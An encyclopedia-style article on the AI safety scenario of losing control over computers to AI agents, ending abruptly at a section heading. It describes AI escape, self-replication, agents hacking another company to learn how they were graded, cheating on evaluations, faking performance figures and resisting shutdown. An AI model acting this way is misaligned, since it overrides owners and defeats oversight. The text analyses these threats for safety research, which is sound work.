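# Loss of control over computers to an AI that replaces existing software

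## What the scenario claims and the terms it needs

Loss of control over computers to an AI that replaces existing software is a threat scenario from AI safety, the field that studies how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. In the scenario, a capable AI takes over work that ordinary programs now do, on more and more machines, until the owners of those machines can no longer direct the AI or remove it. The AI is usually an agent, which Scientific American describes as a model connected to tools and designed to act on its own across many steps. A tool can be a web browser or a command line, which is a text window where a technician types commands to a computer.

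An AI could gain control of computers by two routes. On the invited route, people who want an AI's work give it access, either by installing an agent where they used to run a program or by letting an AI write and update the programs. On the intrusion route, the AI gains access that nobody gave it. Either way, it ends up with broad privileges on many connected computers, uses them in ways the owners do not want, and stays when the owners try to remove it. Privileges are what a machine allows a user or program to do, from reading a few files to administering the whole system. Events in 2026 intensified the worry, above all an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recounts the incident.

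### Five claims

Take one office computer, on which a clerk at a mid-sized firm enters and pays invoices. For the scenario to come true, for this computer and many others, five things have to happen:

1. An AI takes over the job of a program on the computer, or gets in without an invitation.
2. It gains wide privileges there.
3. It reaches many other machines as well.
4. It acts against the wishes of the people who own them.
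5. Those people cannot remove it.

Most of these are already true of something. The firm's antivirus program has wide privileges on every computer in the building, and on those of the vendor's other customers, and nobody minds, because it does what they bought it for and they can uninstall it. A worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, reaches many computers and works against their owners without any AI in it. Its author may gather the machines into a botnet, a set of compromised computers under one remote controller. The scenario puts all of this together, with an AI at the controls. (Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, as IBTimes UK reported in *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).)

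The scenario needs all five claims, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. Multiplying separate estimates of the five would probably give too low a figure, because the claims are linked. Wide privileges on one machine make it easier to reach the next, and an AI on many machines is harder to remove than an AI on one. If each claim had a 50 percent chance, the scenario would have about a 3 percent chance with independent claims, and a 50 percent chance if the claims were always all true or all false. An estimate of how hard removal would be, for instance, should therefore assume that the AI already administers thousands of computers.

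The claim about owners' wishes doesn't require the AI to have aims that conflict with theirs. It could come true through misalignment, a difference between what an AI pursues and what its developers or users want. In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) add "pure malfunctions", faults unrelated to the AI's aims, which they think might still occur even if alignment were solved. An agent may also follow a careless instruction literally. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of phrases like "going rogue", who said that the agents in one Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That is a fair complaint about the phrase, but it weakens the claim less, because the clerk loses the same files whether or not the agent was following instructions.

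### Three kinds of substitution

An AI can take over a program's job in three ways, with quite different powers in each.

The firm may replace an application with an agent. The old invoicing program followed fixed steps, but the agent decides what to do each time it reads an invoice, with whatever privileges the clerk has given it. Often the model runs on its provider's servers, and the office computer holds only a small program that passes along requests and carries out the answers, so the agent stops if the connection is cut. If the firm runs the model on its own hardware, the agent doesn't need that connection and no provider can switch it off. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

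Alternatively, the firm still uses an invoicing program, but an AI has written it. Unlike the agent, the program is ordinary code that a programmer can read and test, and it would keep paying invoices if every AI model in the world went offline. The AI has power only through what it wrote, including any mistakes or hidden functions, and through what it is allowed to change later. It can change little on its own if a human programmer reads and approves every revision. If the AI writes, approves and ships updates by itself, it can alter the program on every machine that runs it.

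In the remaining case, an AI that has compromised the computer replaces a program without permission from anyone at the firm. The AI's power comes from the privileges of the program it replaced and from the owner's mistaken trust in the new one. It gains a lot by replacing security software, which the owner relies on to detect intruders, and almost nothing by replacing a calculator. The new program can be an ordinary one with no AI in it, which the AI controls from elsewhere.

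Agents and AI-written code arrive by the invited route, while unauthorised replacements arrive by the intrusion route. The two routes can combine when an agent a firm has installed uses its position to enter machines it wasn't assigned to.

### Degrees of control over a machine

How much of the clerk's computer an AI controls is a separate question from how it got there. At the lowest level of control, the AI only runs on the computer. Inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, it can use the processor and some memory but cannot open the clerk's files, and the clerk can close it like any other program.

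An AI with a clerk's permissions can do whatever the clerk can, such as read the mail, change the spreadsheets or pay a supplier. Unless the firm has given the AI a separate account, the computer will record its actions as the clerk's. The IT department can still suspend the account it uses.

An AI that administers a computer can install and delete programs, create accounts, and turn off the logs and security tools. It can also alter the software that the owner uses to check the computer, so the owner needs some source of information outside the machine. The dependable remedy is to erase the disk and reinstall the software.

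Control over updates lies outside the clerk's computer. The firm's machines accept new software from a central server, which gets it from vendors, who build it partly from other people's code. The libraries, build tools and update services along the way make up the software supply chain. An AI that can publish at some point in that chain can change every machine downstream without ever having run on any of them. This is why AI-written code may matter most for the claim about reaching many machines, even though it looks like the mildest kind of substitution.

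Keeping the owner out means that people can no longer log in, change settings or uninstall the AI. This probably wouldn't last on a single office computer, because someone would unplug it. It becomes serious when there are many machines, when infected machines reinfect the cleaned ones, or when the firm depends on them too much to switch them off.

Stix and colleagues distinguish between an AI's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and its permissions, which are its authorisations to use them. On the clerk's computer, the link to the firm's bank is an affordance, and the right to pay a bill without asking is a permission. Stix and colleagues recommend the long-established security principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the permissions that the task requires. But they also expect economic and strategic pressure to grant broader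 permissions in settings where more is at stake.

### What counts as losing control

In its plain sense, loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI can no longer direct, correct or stop it, temporarily or permanently. Published definitions differ on how lasting it must be. Stix and colleagues compare two that came out of wide consultation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Suppose the clerk's agent ignores an instruction, deletes the invoice archive, and stops when the clerk closes it. That could count as loss of control under a literal reading of the Code, but not under the *Report*'s definition, because the clerk could still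 stop the agent.

The *Playbook* therefore sorts events into three grades based on severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. One example is OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something without consent after its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
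- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, but possible, to contain, potentially at great cost. The example closest to the clerk's office is a published scenario in which an AI locks administrators out of critical systems. People eventually pull the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

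Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for the bounded and strict grades. They set the lower threshold at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure they took from a 2011 US assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. They justify this threshold with a survey of 130 works, which contained 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 scenarios had enough detail to estimate the economic damage, and all 12 exceeded the threshold, eight as bounded and four as strict.

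For computers this scheme has an awkward gap. Persistence has no measurement of its own: the *Playbook* uses the same cost estimate for both axes, on the reasoning that harms which last longer cost more. That seems fine for a blackout or a war. But picture an AI that sits on a million office computers, does very little, and survives every attempt to delete it. It might well score as a deviation, although its owners have lost control of it in the plainest sense of the words. (The *Playbook* does describe its boundaries as inexact, and invites better measures.)

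Other scales classify incidents differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its Loss of Control Risk Schema. Under the *Playbook*'s test of monetary damage, the same three would be deviations unless the damage passed $1.4 billion. People who disagree about whether loss of control has already happened may therefore agree on the facts but use different scales.

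*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a different complaint, that writers on the subject rarely explain what control is before they discuss losing it. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This takes a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention that keeps running until the goal is met. If the goal is that the firm pays its invoices correctly, somebody must be able to notice a wrong payment, decide what to do about it, and do it. A failure at any one point can break the loop. The loop is one of four requirements. People must also be able to set new goals when the old ones fail, the goals of the various parts of the organisation must not conflict too much, and there must be enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cyberneticists call requisite variety. For example, an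 IT department with a working loop may still lose control if it can clean forty computers a day and an AI compromises a hundred.

On this account, control is always held by a particular person or group at a particular level, so the clerk may have lost control of one computer while the IT department keeps control of the network. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of AI agents that were working on the code of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, and inadvertently shut systems down, affecting communications worldwide. Counting this as loss of control stretches the concept well beyond what the scenario needs, since an AI that breaks the invoicing program and does nothing more has not taken over anything. The loop is still a good way to locate a failure. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues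 that the current weak point is sensing, because the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

### Breaking in, breaking out, escape and infiltration

News coverage uses "rogue AI" for several things. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is unauthorised access by technical means or trickery. Human criminals do the same, at a cost that Sourbut puts at trillions of dollars a year but considers largely manageable. This is the intrusion route to the clerk's computer.

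In common usage, breaking out means that an AI gets past a sandbox or other barrier around it. Full escape means that a working copy of the AI also runs where its developer cannot reach it. The AI might have made that copy through self-replication, which means starting a working copy of itself on another machine. The copy would also be a rogue deployment, a broader term for any AI that runs without the knowledge or control of those responsible for it, including a hidden copy on the developer's own servers. If an AI breaks into the clerk's office computer while its model still runs at its developer's data centre, the developer can shut the model down there, but cannot stop it that way after a full escape.

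Insider infiltration belongs to the invited route because an agent that already has the clerk's password doesn't need to break in. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, describes a trusted AI insider that causes harm to achieve its goals, and calls this "a credible reality". Sourbut, writing in October 2026, says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, but that full escape and insider infiltration are hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". The two judgements are compatible if "credible" means that employers should prepare for the danger, as personnel security also does with human insiders.

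Different kinds of evidence support different claims. Adoption figures show how much access people have handed over, but not what an AI will do with it. Experiments can establish that a model is able to copy itself or take over a machine, but under conditions that researchers built and often on their instructions. Incidents happen on real networks, but the public hears only about those that somebody detected and disclosed, so they are a poor guide to frequency. They are also a doubtful guide to motive. A security expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* points out that inadequate containment does not show that an AI chose to escape. Past worms and outages provide real speeds and repair times, but for software that could not change its plans. Written scenarios can be used to check whether the steps fit together, and forecasts record what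 informed people expect, but neither is an observation of an actual loss of control.

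## Theoretical arguments and written scenarios

Writers on AI safety argued that this scenario could happen years before any agent could do office work on a computer. They gave three arguments: that having more computers helps with almost any goal, that competition makes firms hand over systems they can't afford to take back, and that many machines running one AI can go wrong at the same time. No single argument supports all five claims.

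### More computers help with most goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable AI systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general pattern instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. For computers, the argument goes like this:

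1. A capable AI has a goal and plans how to reach it.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with more computing power, and an AI that somebody has switched off can reach hardly any.
3. A capable planner takes the steps that help, unless its goal or its circumstances count against them.
4. Therefore a capable AI will tend to acquire computers and avoid shutdown, whatever its goal.

An AI can have a reason to resist being closed without being hostile to anyone. For example, an agent whose only goal is to pay invoices correctly has a reason to stop a clerk from closing it, because it cannot pay invoices once it is closed.

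The argument is weakest in what it assumes about the AI's goal. If the clerk's agent has three hundred invoices to pay by Friday, one computer is enough, and the agent has no reason to keep running after that. Its goal may also include limits, such as using only the access the firm has given it. The argument therefore applies only to an AI with an open-ended goal that outweighs everything else, and a critic can fairly ask why ordinary training would produce one.

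One reply is that even a goal with an end date can give an agent reason to take over machines it wasn't given, if the task is hard enough. In a simple model, p is the agent's chance of success with the machines it has, g is the amount that extra machines would add, and q is the chance that somebody catches the agent and stops the task. If getting caught has no other consequence for the agent, taking the machines helps whenever (1 − q)(p + g) is larger than p. When q is 10 percent, an agent that would succeed 90 percent of the time with its own machines and 98 percent with extra ones does better to leave the extra ones alone, because taking them lowers its chance to about 88 percent. On a task where the extra machines would raise its chance from 10 to 50 percent, taking them gives it a 45 percent chance even after accounting for the risk of getting caught.

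Training may also push models in this direction. According to *Landmark new METR report*, a commentary by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours on a 2026 study by METR, which evaluates what AI models can do on their own, developers reward models for attacking problems aggressively by any means they find or, more precisely, for convincing people that the problems are solved. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face did so in pursuit of only a limited goal.

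All of this is evidence of unauthorized access during a task. It gives much less support to the idea that an AI would stay on the machines and resist removal, because an agent seeking a score doesn't need the machines once it has the score. The argument that an AI would stay still depends on the AI having a goal that outlasts the task.

AI Impacts' wiki page *Will malign AI agents control the future?* rates four arguments for human loss of control. It finds the argument from powerful agents with bad goals the most suggestive, "though not watertight", and sets a high burden of proof because the destruction of everything is so implausible. Losing control of thousands of computers is a much smaller event, so the burden of proof for this scenario should be lower.

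The argument also gives a motive but no method. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, object that writers in this tradition don't specify how misaligned aims would lead to large-scale damage. They think this vagueness is a practical problem because readers may conclude that the world can safely wait for clearer signs.

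### Handing over systems that are hard to take back

The argument from competition needs no scheming AI, and at first no especially capable one:

1. An AI does some job more cheaply or quickly than the people and programs that did it before.
2. A firm that holds back loses business to firms that don't, so each hands over the job even if all of them would prefer to wait.
3. After each handover, the firm gives up part of what it would need to reverse it, such as staff, old software and knowledge of the work.
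4. Therefore the cost of taking systems back rises with every step, until firms can no longer afford it.

At the clerk's firm this might take three years. In the first year, an agent reads the invoices and the clerk approves each payment. In the second, a competitor stops requiring approvals, pays its suppliers the same day and gets a discount, and the firm does the same. By the third, the clerk has left, the licence for the old invoicing program has lapsed, and nobody remembers which suppliers have special terms. The firm could have gone back at any point, but doing so became a little harder each year.

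Several writers have described this process at the scale of a whole economy. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined people handing decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, and gradually losing the ability to correct them. His fellow researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another and are hard for anyone to stop. In a later version by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Stix and colleagues, people must decide when and how to physically stop the web, and even the best case brings "decades of economic dislocation, deprivation, and possibly famine". Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call the general process gradual disempowerment. As Dubber and Lazar summarise it, the economy, culture and governments come to rely less on human input, and so lose the mechanisms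 that kept them in line with human values.

Some people who discuss AI's dangers find this slow version more plausible than a seizure of power. The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) compares several bad outcomes and guesses that if artificial general intelligence turns out badly, it will be through a "hot mess", in which many factors add up and no single event is to blame. The slow version is also compatible with a common sceptical position. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects "fast takeoff" scenarios, in which AI abilities leap ahead in a short time. Without such a leap, an AI is less likely to suddenly outwit everybody, but firms can still become dependent on it.

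AI Impacts makes the strongest objection, which is that people do not generally lose power by owning software that far outperforms them. A payroll program calculates wages faster and more accurately than any accounts department, and it strengthens the firm that owns it. Calculators also outperform their owners without taking power from them, so superior performance alone does not cause owners to lose power.

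Owners keep control of ordinary software for three reasons that might not hold for a capable agent. First, they can check its work. A payroll program calculates by known rules and leaves the decisions to people, whereas a firm that buys an agent to handle its invoices does so to avoid checking every decision. Second, a payroll program does nothing new when someone tries to uninstall it. Any difficulty in removing it was built in by a programmer, but an agent that can plan could respond to the attempt itself. Third, the firm can buy another payroll program, but it can take the invoices back from the agent only if some other person or program can still do the work.

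Dependence alone does not answer the objection. Plenty of firms run ageing programs that would cost too much to replace, but they haven't lost control of their computers to those programs, because the programs do not exploit that dependence. If anyone gains power over such a firm, it is the vendor, who can raise the price. A firm would lose control to an AI only if the AI also acted against the firm's wishes and its vendor was unable or unwilling to correct it. Competition explains why a firm might find an AI too expensive to remove, but not why the firm would want to remove it.

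Speed could make the dependence worse. AI Impacts also rates the argument that automation could make events move too fast for people to review or prepare for. It finds this suggestive, but notes that the same reasoning would support concern about a wide range of technologies. If the loss of control is gradual, people may find it hard to say when it happened, especially in advance. The clerk's firm, for example, had no obvious last chance to prevent it during those three years. Stix and colleagues describe this difficulty as a "creeping problem".

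### Many machines running one AI

Christiano's essay also describes a point beyond which people could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. The argument is that copies of one model share their weights, and therefore their flaws and any hidden tendencies. If the same situation reaches many copies together, through an update, a news event or a particular kind of input, it can set off the same behaviour in all of them. The machines can then fail or turn against their owners at the same time, even if the copies never communicate.

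The danger can change greatly even if the average number of failures stays the same. For example, an office might have a thousand computers, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, about ten fail every month, and an IT department that can clean forty a day fixes them in a morning. If they always fail together, the average is still ten a month, but nothing happens in 99 months out of 100. In the remaining month, the office loses every computer at once, and the department needs 25 days to clean them all. Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes.

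Copies of an AI that share the same weights may still behave differently. One copy might pay invoices while another sorts job applications, each with its own instructions, files and permissions, and the same model can give different answers to the same request. Shared weights also make flaws easier to find and fix. A flaw that testers find in one copy is probably present in all of them, and one correction can fix them all, whereas different AIs would each need a separate investigation.

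The reply depends on timing. Testing one copy protects the others only if the test includes the situation that triggers the fault, and a correction helps only if the owners can still deliver it. Once an AI controls the update service, they can no longer use it to make repairs. Having the same model on every machine therefore looks like an advantage before control is lost and a serious handicap afterwards. The argument is also stronger for failure than for defection, because an ordinary bug can make a thousand machines fail together, but they can turn on their owners together only if the model has some tendency to do so.

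### What the published scenarios assume

A written scenario has to join these ideas into a sequence of events. Authors usually assume some of the five claims and argue for others, and they differ a good deal in which ones they assume.

Stix and colleagues use "CyberChain Reaction", a story by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux (2025) of the research organisation RAND, as an example of bounded loss of control. In the version they reproduce, organisations quickly adopt a security AI because it sharply reduces the number of incidents, and by 2027 it is used across sectors. In 2028 it starts to pursue "perfect security". It floods security teams with alerts, acts without them, treats human delay as a risk and locks out administrators. When people try to shut it down, it treats the attempt as another threat. Hospitals and ports slow drastically, but the AI keeps optimising without detecting the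 harm. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI is embedded in backups and in firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine. The United States eventually turns to foreign aid.

The story plausibly explains steps that escape stories tend to skip. Firms have an obvious reason to install the AI, a security product needs wide privileges, and the conflict with the owners arises from the job they gave it. The story is weakest on how the AI could be removed, because it leaves out the vendor, which could normally withdraw an update or stop serving the model. It also assumes that a single product reaches government, banking, healthcare and transport within about two years.

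Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen's story (2024) begins in a data centre where developers are training an AI. The AI takes control of the data centre, fakes its performance figures so that its overseers see nothing wrong, and finds security flaws that allow it to escape. It copies itself to data centres around the world as a precaution, then helps terrorist groups make biological weapons. The surrounding report, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues at length that misalignment is the default result of training powerful AI, which supports the story's premise that the AI would come into conflict with people. The passage that Stix and colleagues quote gives the escape and the spread about a sentence each. Nobody in the story replaces a program with an AI, because the computers are only a means to the weapons.

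METR published a more detailed account of replication in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. In this model, an AI's weights first get beyond its developer's control, and agents that nobody directs begin to run on them. The agents then earn money, buy hardware to run more copies, and avoid shutdown long enough to build up a large population, which may then do harm.

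METR attached rough estimates to some stages. One source of income could be business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose by email as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. If rogue agents captured 5 percent of that market, METR reckoned, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It estimated that gaming hardware sold to consumers made up about 10 percent of the computing power then available for running AI models, so the agents would not depend entirely on data centres. It also consulted specialists, and concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their machines from the authorities. (The practical limits of hardware are a matter of dispute.)

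METR found no decisive barrier to replication on a large scale, but it gave this threat model lower priority. It was unsure that a large population of rogue AIs would make a catastrophe much more likely or much worse, since people who want to do harm with AI can do so without replication. It still thought that some of the abilities involved, such as operating without human support, were worth testing because they play a part in other dangers.

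The agents in METR's model can buy or rent most of their machines, so they needn't take over anyone else's. An office clerk would be more likely to encounter an agent posing as a supplier with an urgent invoice than one that had replaced the invoicing program. Such agents could become numerous and hard to remove while owners kept control of almost all existing computers.

Dubber and Lazar argue that states have two motives to build AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. A state could use them to coerce rivals by threatening their electricity, fuel and water. It could also use them to retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government or cut the government off from its networks, which might appeal to a smaller country that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Rivalry would then push states to field such agents before testing them properly. Software that escapes control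 and spreads copies of itself is not limited by fuel and ammunition, which a robot weapon eventually runs out of.

This scenario explains unusually well why people might be unable to stop the AI. A system meant to retaliate after its commanders are gone has to work without their orders, so its builders would have to make it hard to disable. The state would want this resistance to shutdown, whereas in other scenarios it comes from a fault or from the AI's own planning.

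Dubber and Lazar answer three objections, with mixed success:

- Autonomous agents may be too fragile, since AI models mishandle unexpected inputs and an enemy would supply plenty. They reply that network traffic follows well-specified rules, so an agent has less to misread than a robot on a battlefield. They add that the worms WannaCry and NotPetya did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without being able to adapt at all. The worms show that simple code can do great damage, but not that a complicated agent would keep working for months without supervision, and Dubber and Lazar concede that they cannot dismiss the objection.
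- Large models may be too bulky to copy unnoticed. They point to data breaches in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks without timely detection. But a theft needs to go unnoticed only once, whereas a model spread over many machines must go on exchanging data for as long as it runs. They accept that this would limit both its speed and its stealth.
- States might simply ban such agents. The reply is strongest here. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state that reveals one to inspectors destroys its value. Code also leaks, as it did when a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency.

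When they wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They considered the last stage of an attack, in which the agent decides for itself how to carry out its mission, to be the least developed. The Hugging Face incident a year later suggests that agents have become more capable at this stage, although the agents involved were not weapons and no state had deployed them.

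An AI agent could replicate without copying its model's weights. It could copy only its instructions, personality and notes to another server and keep using a commercial model over the internet. That text can fit in about 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, 20 million times as much. Copies whose instructions happened to make them better at spreading would become more common, so the population might grow harder to control without anyone intending it. Each copy depends on the company that runs the model, which can cut off copies it recognises, but this protection weakens as open-weight models improve.

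The table sorts the scenarios by what they take for granted.

| Scenario | Takes for granted | Gives reasons for |
|---|---|---|
| CyberChain Reaction | One product in use across sectors; a vendor that cannot stop it | Adoption, wide privileges, conflict with the owners |
| Barnett and Gillen's data-centre story | Escape and worldwide spread | Conflict with people, in the surrounding report; difficult removal, through spare copies |
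| METR's rogue replication | Agents that nobody controls | Spread, difficult removal |
| Military cyber agents | The moment at which the state loses control | Intrusion, spread, difficult removal |
| Agents that copy only their instructions | Agents outside human control; continued access to a model | Spread |

The best-supported parts of these stories involve different AIs. The conflict in "CyberChain Reaction" is believable because the AI is a security product with legitimate privileges, while the spread in METR's model is believable because the agents are criminals that buy their own hardware. These are good reasons to expect each behavior separately, but not yet to expect one AI that does both.

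### What the damage estimates measure

Stix and colleagues, who grade scenarios by cost, estimated that the one in "CyberChain Reaction" would cost $13.3 trillion. The story includes no dollar figure, so they used a severe hurricane as a comparison because it also closes ports, disrupts hospitals and cuts off supplies. They assumed that only the United States was affected.

The upper bound is based on Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017 and caused about $90 billion of damage, or 87 percent of the territory's yearly economic output. The same share of US yearly output ($29.18 trillion) is $25.4 trillion. The lower bound, $1.28 trillion, assumes that Hurricane Sandy hit the whole country as hard as it hit 22 million people in New York and New Jersey in 2012. The average of the two bounds is $13.3 trillion.

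The choice of average matters a great deal because the upper bound is twenty times the lower one. The geometric mean, which treats "twenty times more" and "twenty times less" as equally large differences, would be about $5.7 trillion. The comparison with Puerto Rico could overstate the damage, because hurricanes wreck houses and roads, which the AI leaves standing. It could also understate the damage, because Puerto Rico could get help from the mainland, while a country that is paralysed everywhere has no unaffected region to send help. The grade is much more certain than the dollar figure, since even the lower bound is about 900 times the $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control.

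The scale from 0 to 100 on which they plot the scenarios hides most of this uncertainty. It is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in damage adds the same number of points:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The threshold scores 62, and a loss of $550 trillion, roughly the value assigned to human extinction, scores 100. "CyberChain Reaction" scores 89. Its two bounds score 82 and 91, a gap of nine points for a twentyfold difference in damage.

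Barnett and Gillen's story also scores 89, at $14.4 trillion. Stix and colleagues based this figure on the cost of a pandemic rather than the loss of computers, because the story ends with the release of biological weapons. They averaged two estimates of the cost of COVID-19, $13.8 trillion and $15 trillion. The near tie is therefore between the cost of a paralysed country and the cost of a pandemic. Losing the same data centres would have cost far less if the AI had done nothing with them.

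The scenario closest to an AI that spreads through computers and controls their software comes from Shah and colleagues (2022). In it, an AI hacks into other systems to run illicit copies of itself, and the copies steal billions of dollars. The AI uses the money to bribe people to approve its software changes without regard to what they contain. Stix and colleagues price this scenario at $3 billion, the lowest figure of the twelve, counting only the stolen money. Their estimate leaves out the cost of finding the copies and repairing the software, which might well be larger for the owners of the machines.

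The comparison also omits most of the argument from competition. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method but included the production web, at $16.7 trillion. They got that figure by applying the 15 percent fall in world output between 1929 and 1932 to today's economy, and they call it conservative because the story describes decades of disruption.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts scenarios by whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible", which is closer to what a computer's owner wants to know. He divides the "extremely costly" scenarios into accidents, which call for automatic circuit breakers, and adversarial cases, which call for graduated escalation. "CyberChain Reaction" fits neither category very well. The AI is not hostile to anyone, so the loss of control began as an accident,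 but the AI would treat a circuit breaker as an attack.

### What a story can establish

A coherent story can show that an outcome is possible if its assumptions hold, and it can make those assumptions explicit. "CyberChain Reaction" spells out who does what in 2028, so its missing vendor is much easier to notice than it would be in a general warning about AI security products. An engineer could then ask whether real products have an off switch that the AI cannot reach.

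Adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less probable, because each added step also has to happen. A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, has about an 11 percent chance of coming true exactly as written. The failure of one step doesn't refute the general scenario, though, because an AI might reach the same position by a path that nobody has written about. Stix and colleagues accordingly give no probabilities for their twelve scenarios. The number of stories in the literature doesn't show how likely the general scenario is, because authors choose what to write about.

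Planners can use a scenario without determining how likely it is. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and had to recommend a response. The exercise assumed the emergency had occurred, so its results concern how officials might respond and what they would need to prepare.

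## How far AI already does the work of existing software

"CyberChain Reaction" and similar stories assume that organisations will install AI widely and give it broad privileges. Readers can check that assumption against events because companies advertise their agents, describe the permissions those agents need and answer surveys about how much they use them. Such surveys don't cover programs that an intruder has secretly replaced, so the evidence here concerns only AI that organisations choose to install.

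### Agents in place of applications

In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI each released always-on agents. OpenAI's are called Dots. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). With permission, it can also work directly on its owner's laptop. When it has no task, it looks for ways to help, and while doing so it can read its owner's apps but cannot send messages or change anything. A separate check called auto-review must clear any action that could affect the owner's accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent.

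When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, the dot detected the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for approval before sending it. OpenAI also previewed specialist dots, which have their own identity and credentials and which an employer sets up for a single job. It tested them internally on procurement and invoice processing, so clerical jobs are among the first that OpenAI has tried to give to an agent.

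*Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that by December, Dots could sign in to websites using a password manager. Users could watch, stop or redirect the agents' work from a phone. For large companies, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as "enabled by default", while Ortiz dates the default to 13 January, after a free trial. Either way, a firm that does nothing ends up with agents available to its staff. But a dot can't do much without connected apps, and users choose which apps to connect and what a dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

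Meta's agent, Muse, also has a dedicated cloud computer, which stores the data and login credentials for every service its owner connects, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and smart home apps among the services Muse needs. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its owner. Only adults in the United States could use it at launch, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but is separated from Muse at the system level. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the owner, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains. Fast Company Middle East quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warned that agents of this kind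 could leak medical information "or even deplete bank accounts" with little input from users.

Microsoft's Project Solara is a platform for new kinds of devices, such as an access badge with a screen and a camera, on which people would call up agents instead of opening applications. The devices are still concepts, though hundreds of Microsoft employees use them and the company has planned pilots with firms such as Best Buy and CVS Health. They still run a conventional operating system, based on the open-source version of Android, and IT administrators manage them with the same tool they use for PCs.

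Dots and Muse have roughly as much control over a machine as the clerk does. They can use the accounts their owners connect, but they don't administer the firm's computers. Windows has a similar limit for agents that run on a PC. Under the rules in Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features*, an agent must not have more permissions than the user who started it. This protects the firm well if the user is a clerk with an ordinary account, but less well if the user is an IT administrator, whose agent could in principle receive administrator's rights without breaking that particular rule.

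Both companies can also switch their agents off, because Dots and Muse run in the cloud. "CyberChain Reaction" leaves out this step. But cloud hosting also puts a great many people's credentials on one company's infrastructure. Meta gives each person a separate machine so that a fault in one Muse should not expose anyone else's accounts. Every Muse depends on the same Sentinel design, though, so a flaw in Sentinel could affect all of them at once.

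### How many organisations use agents

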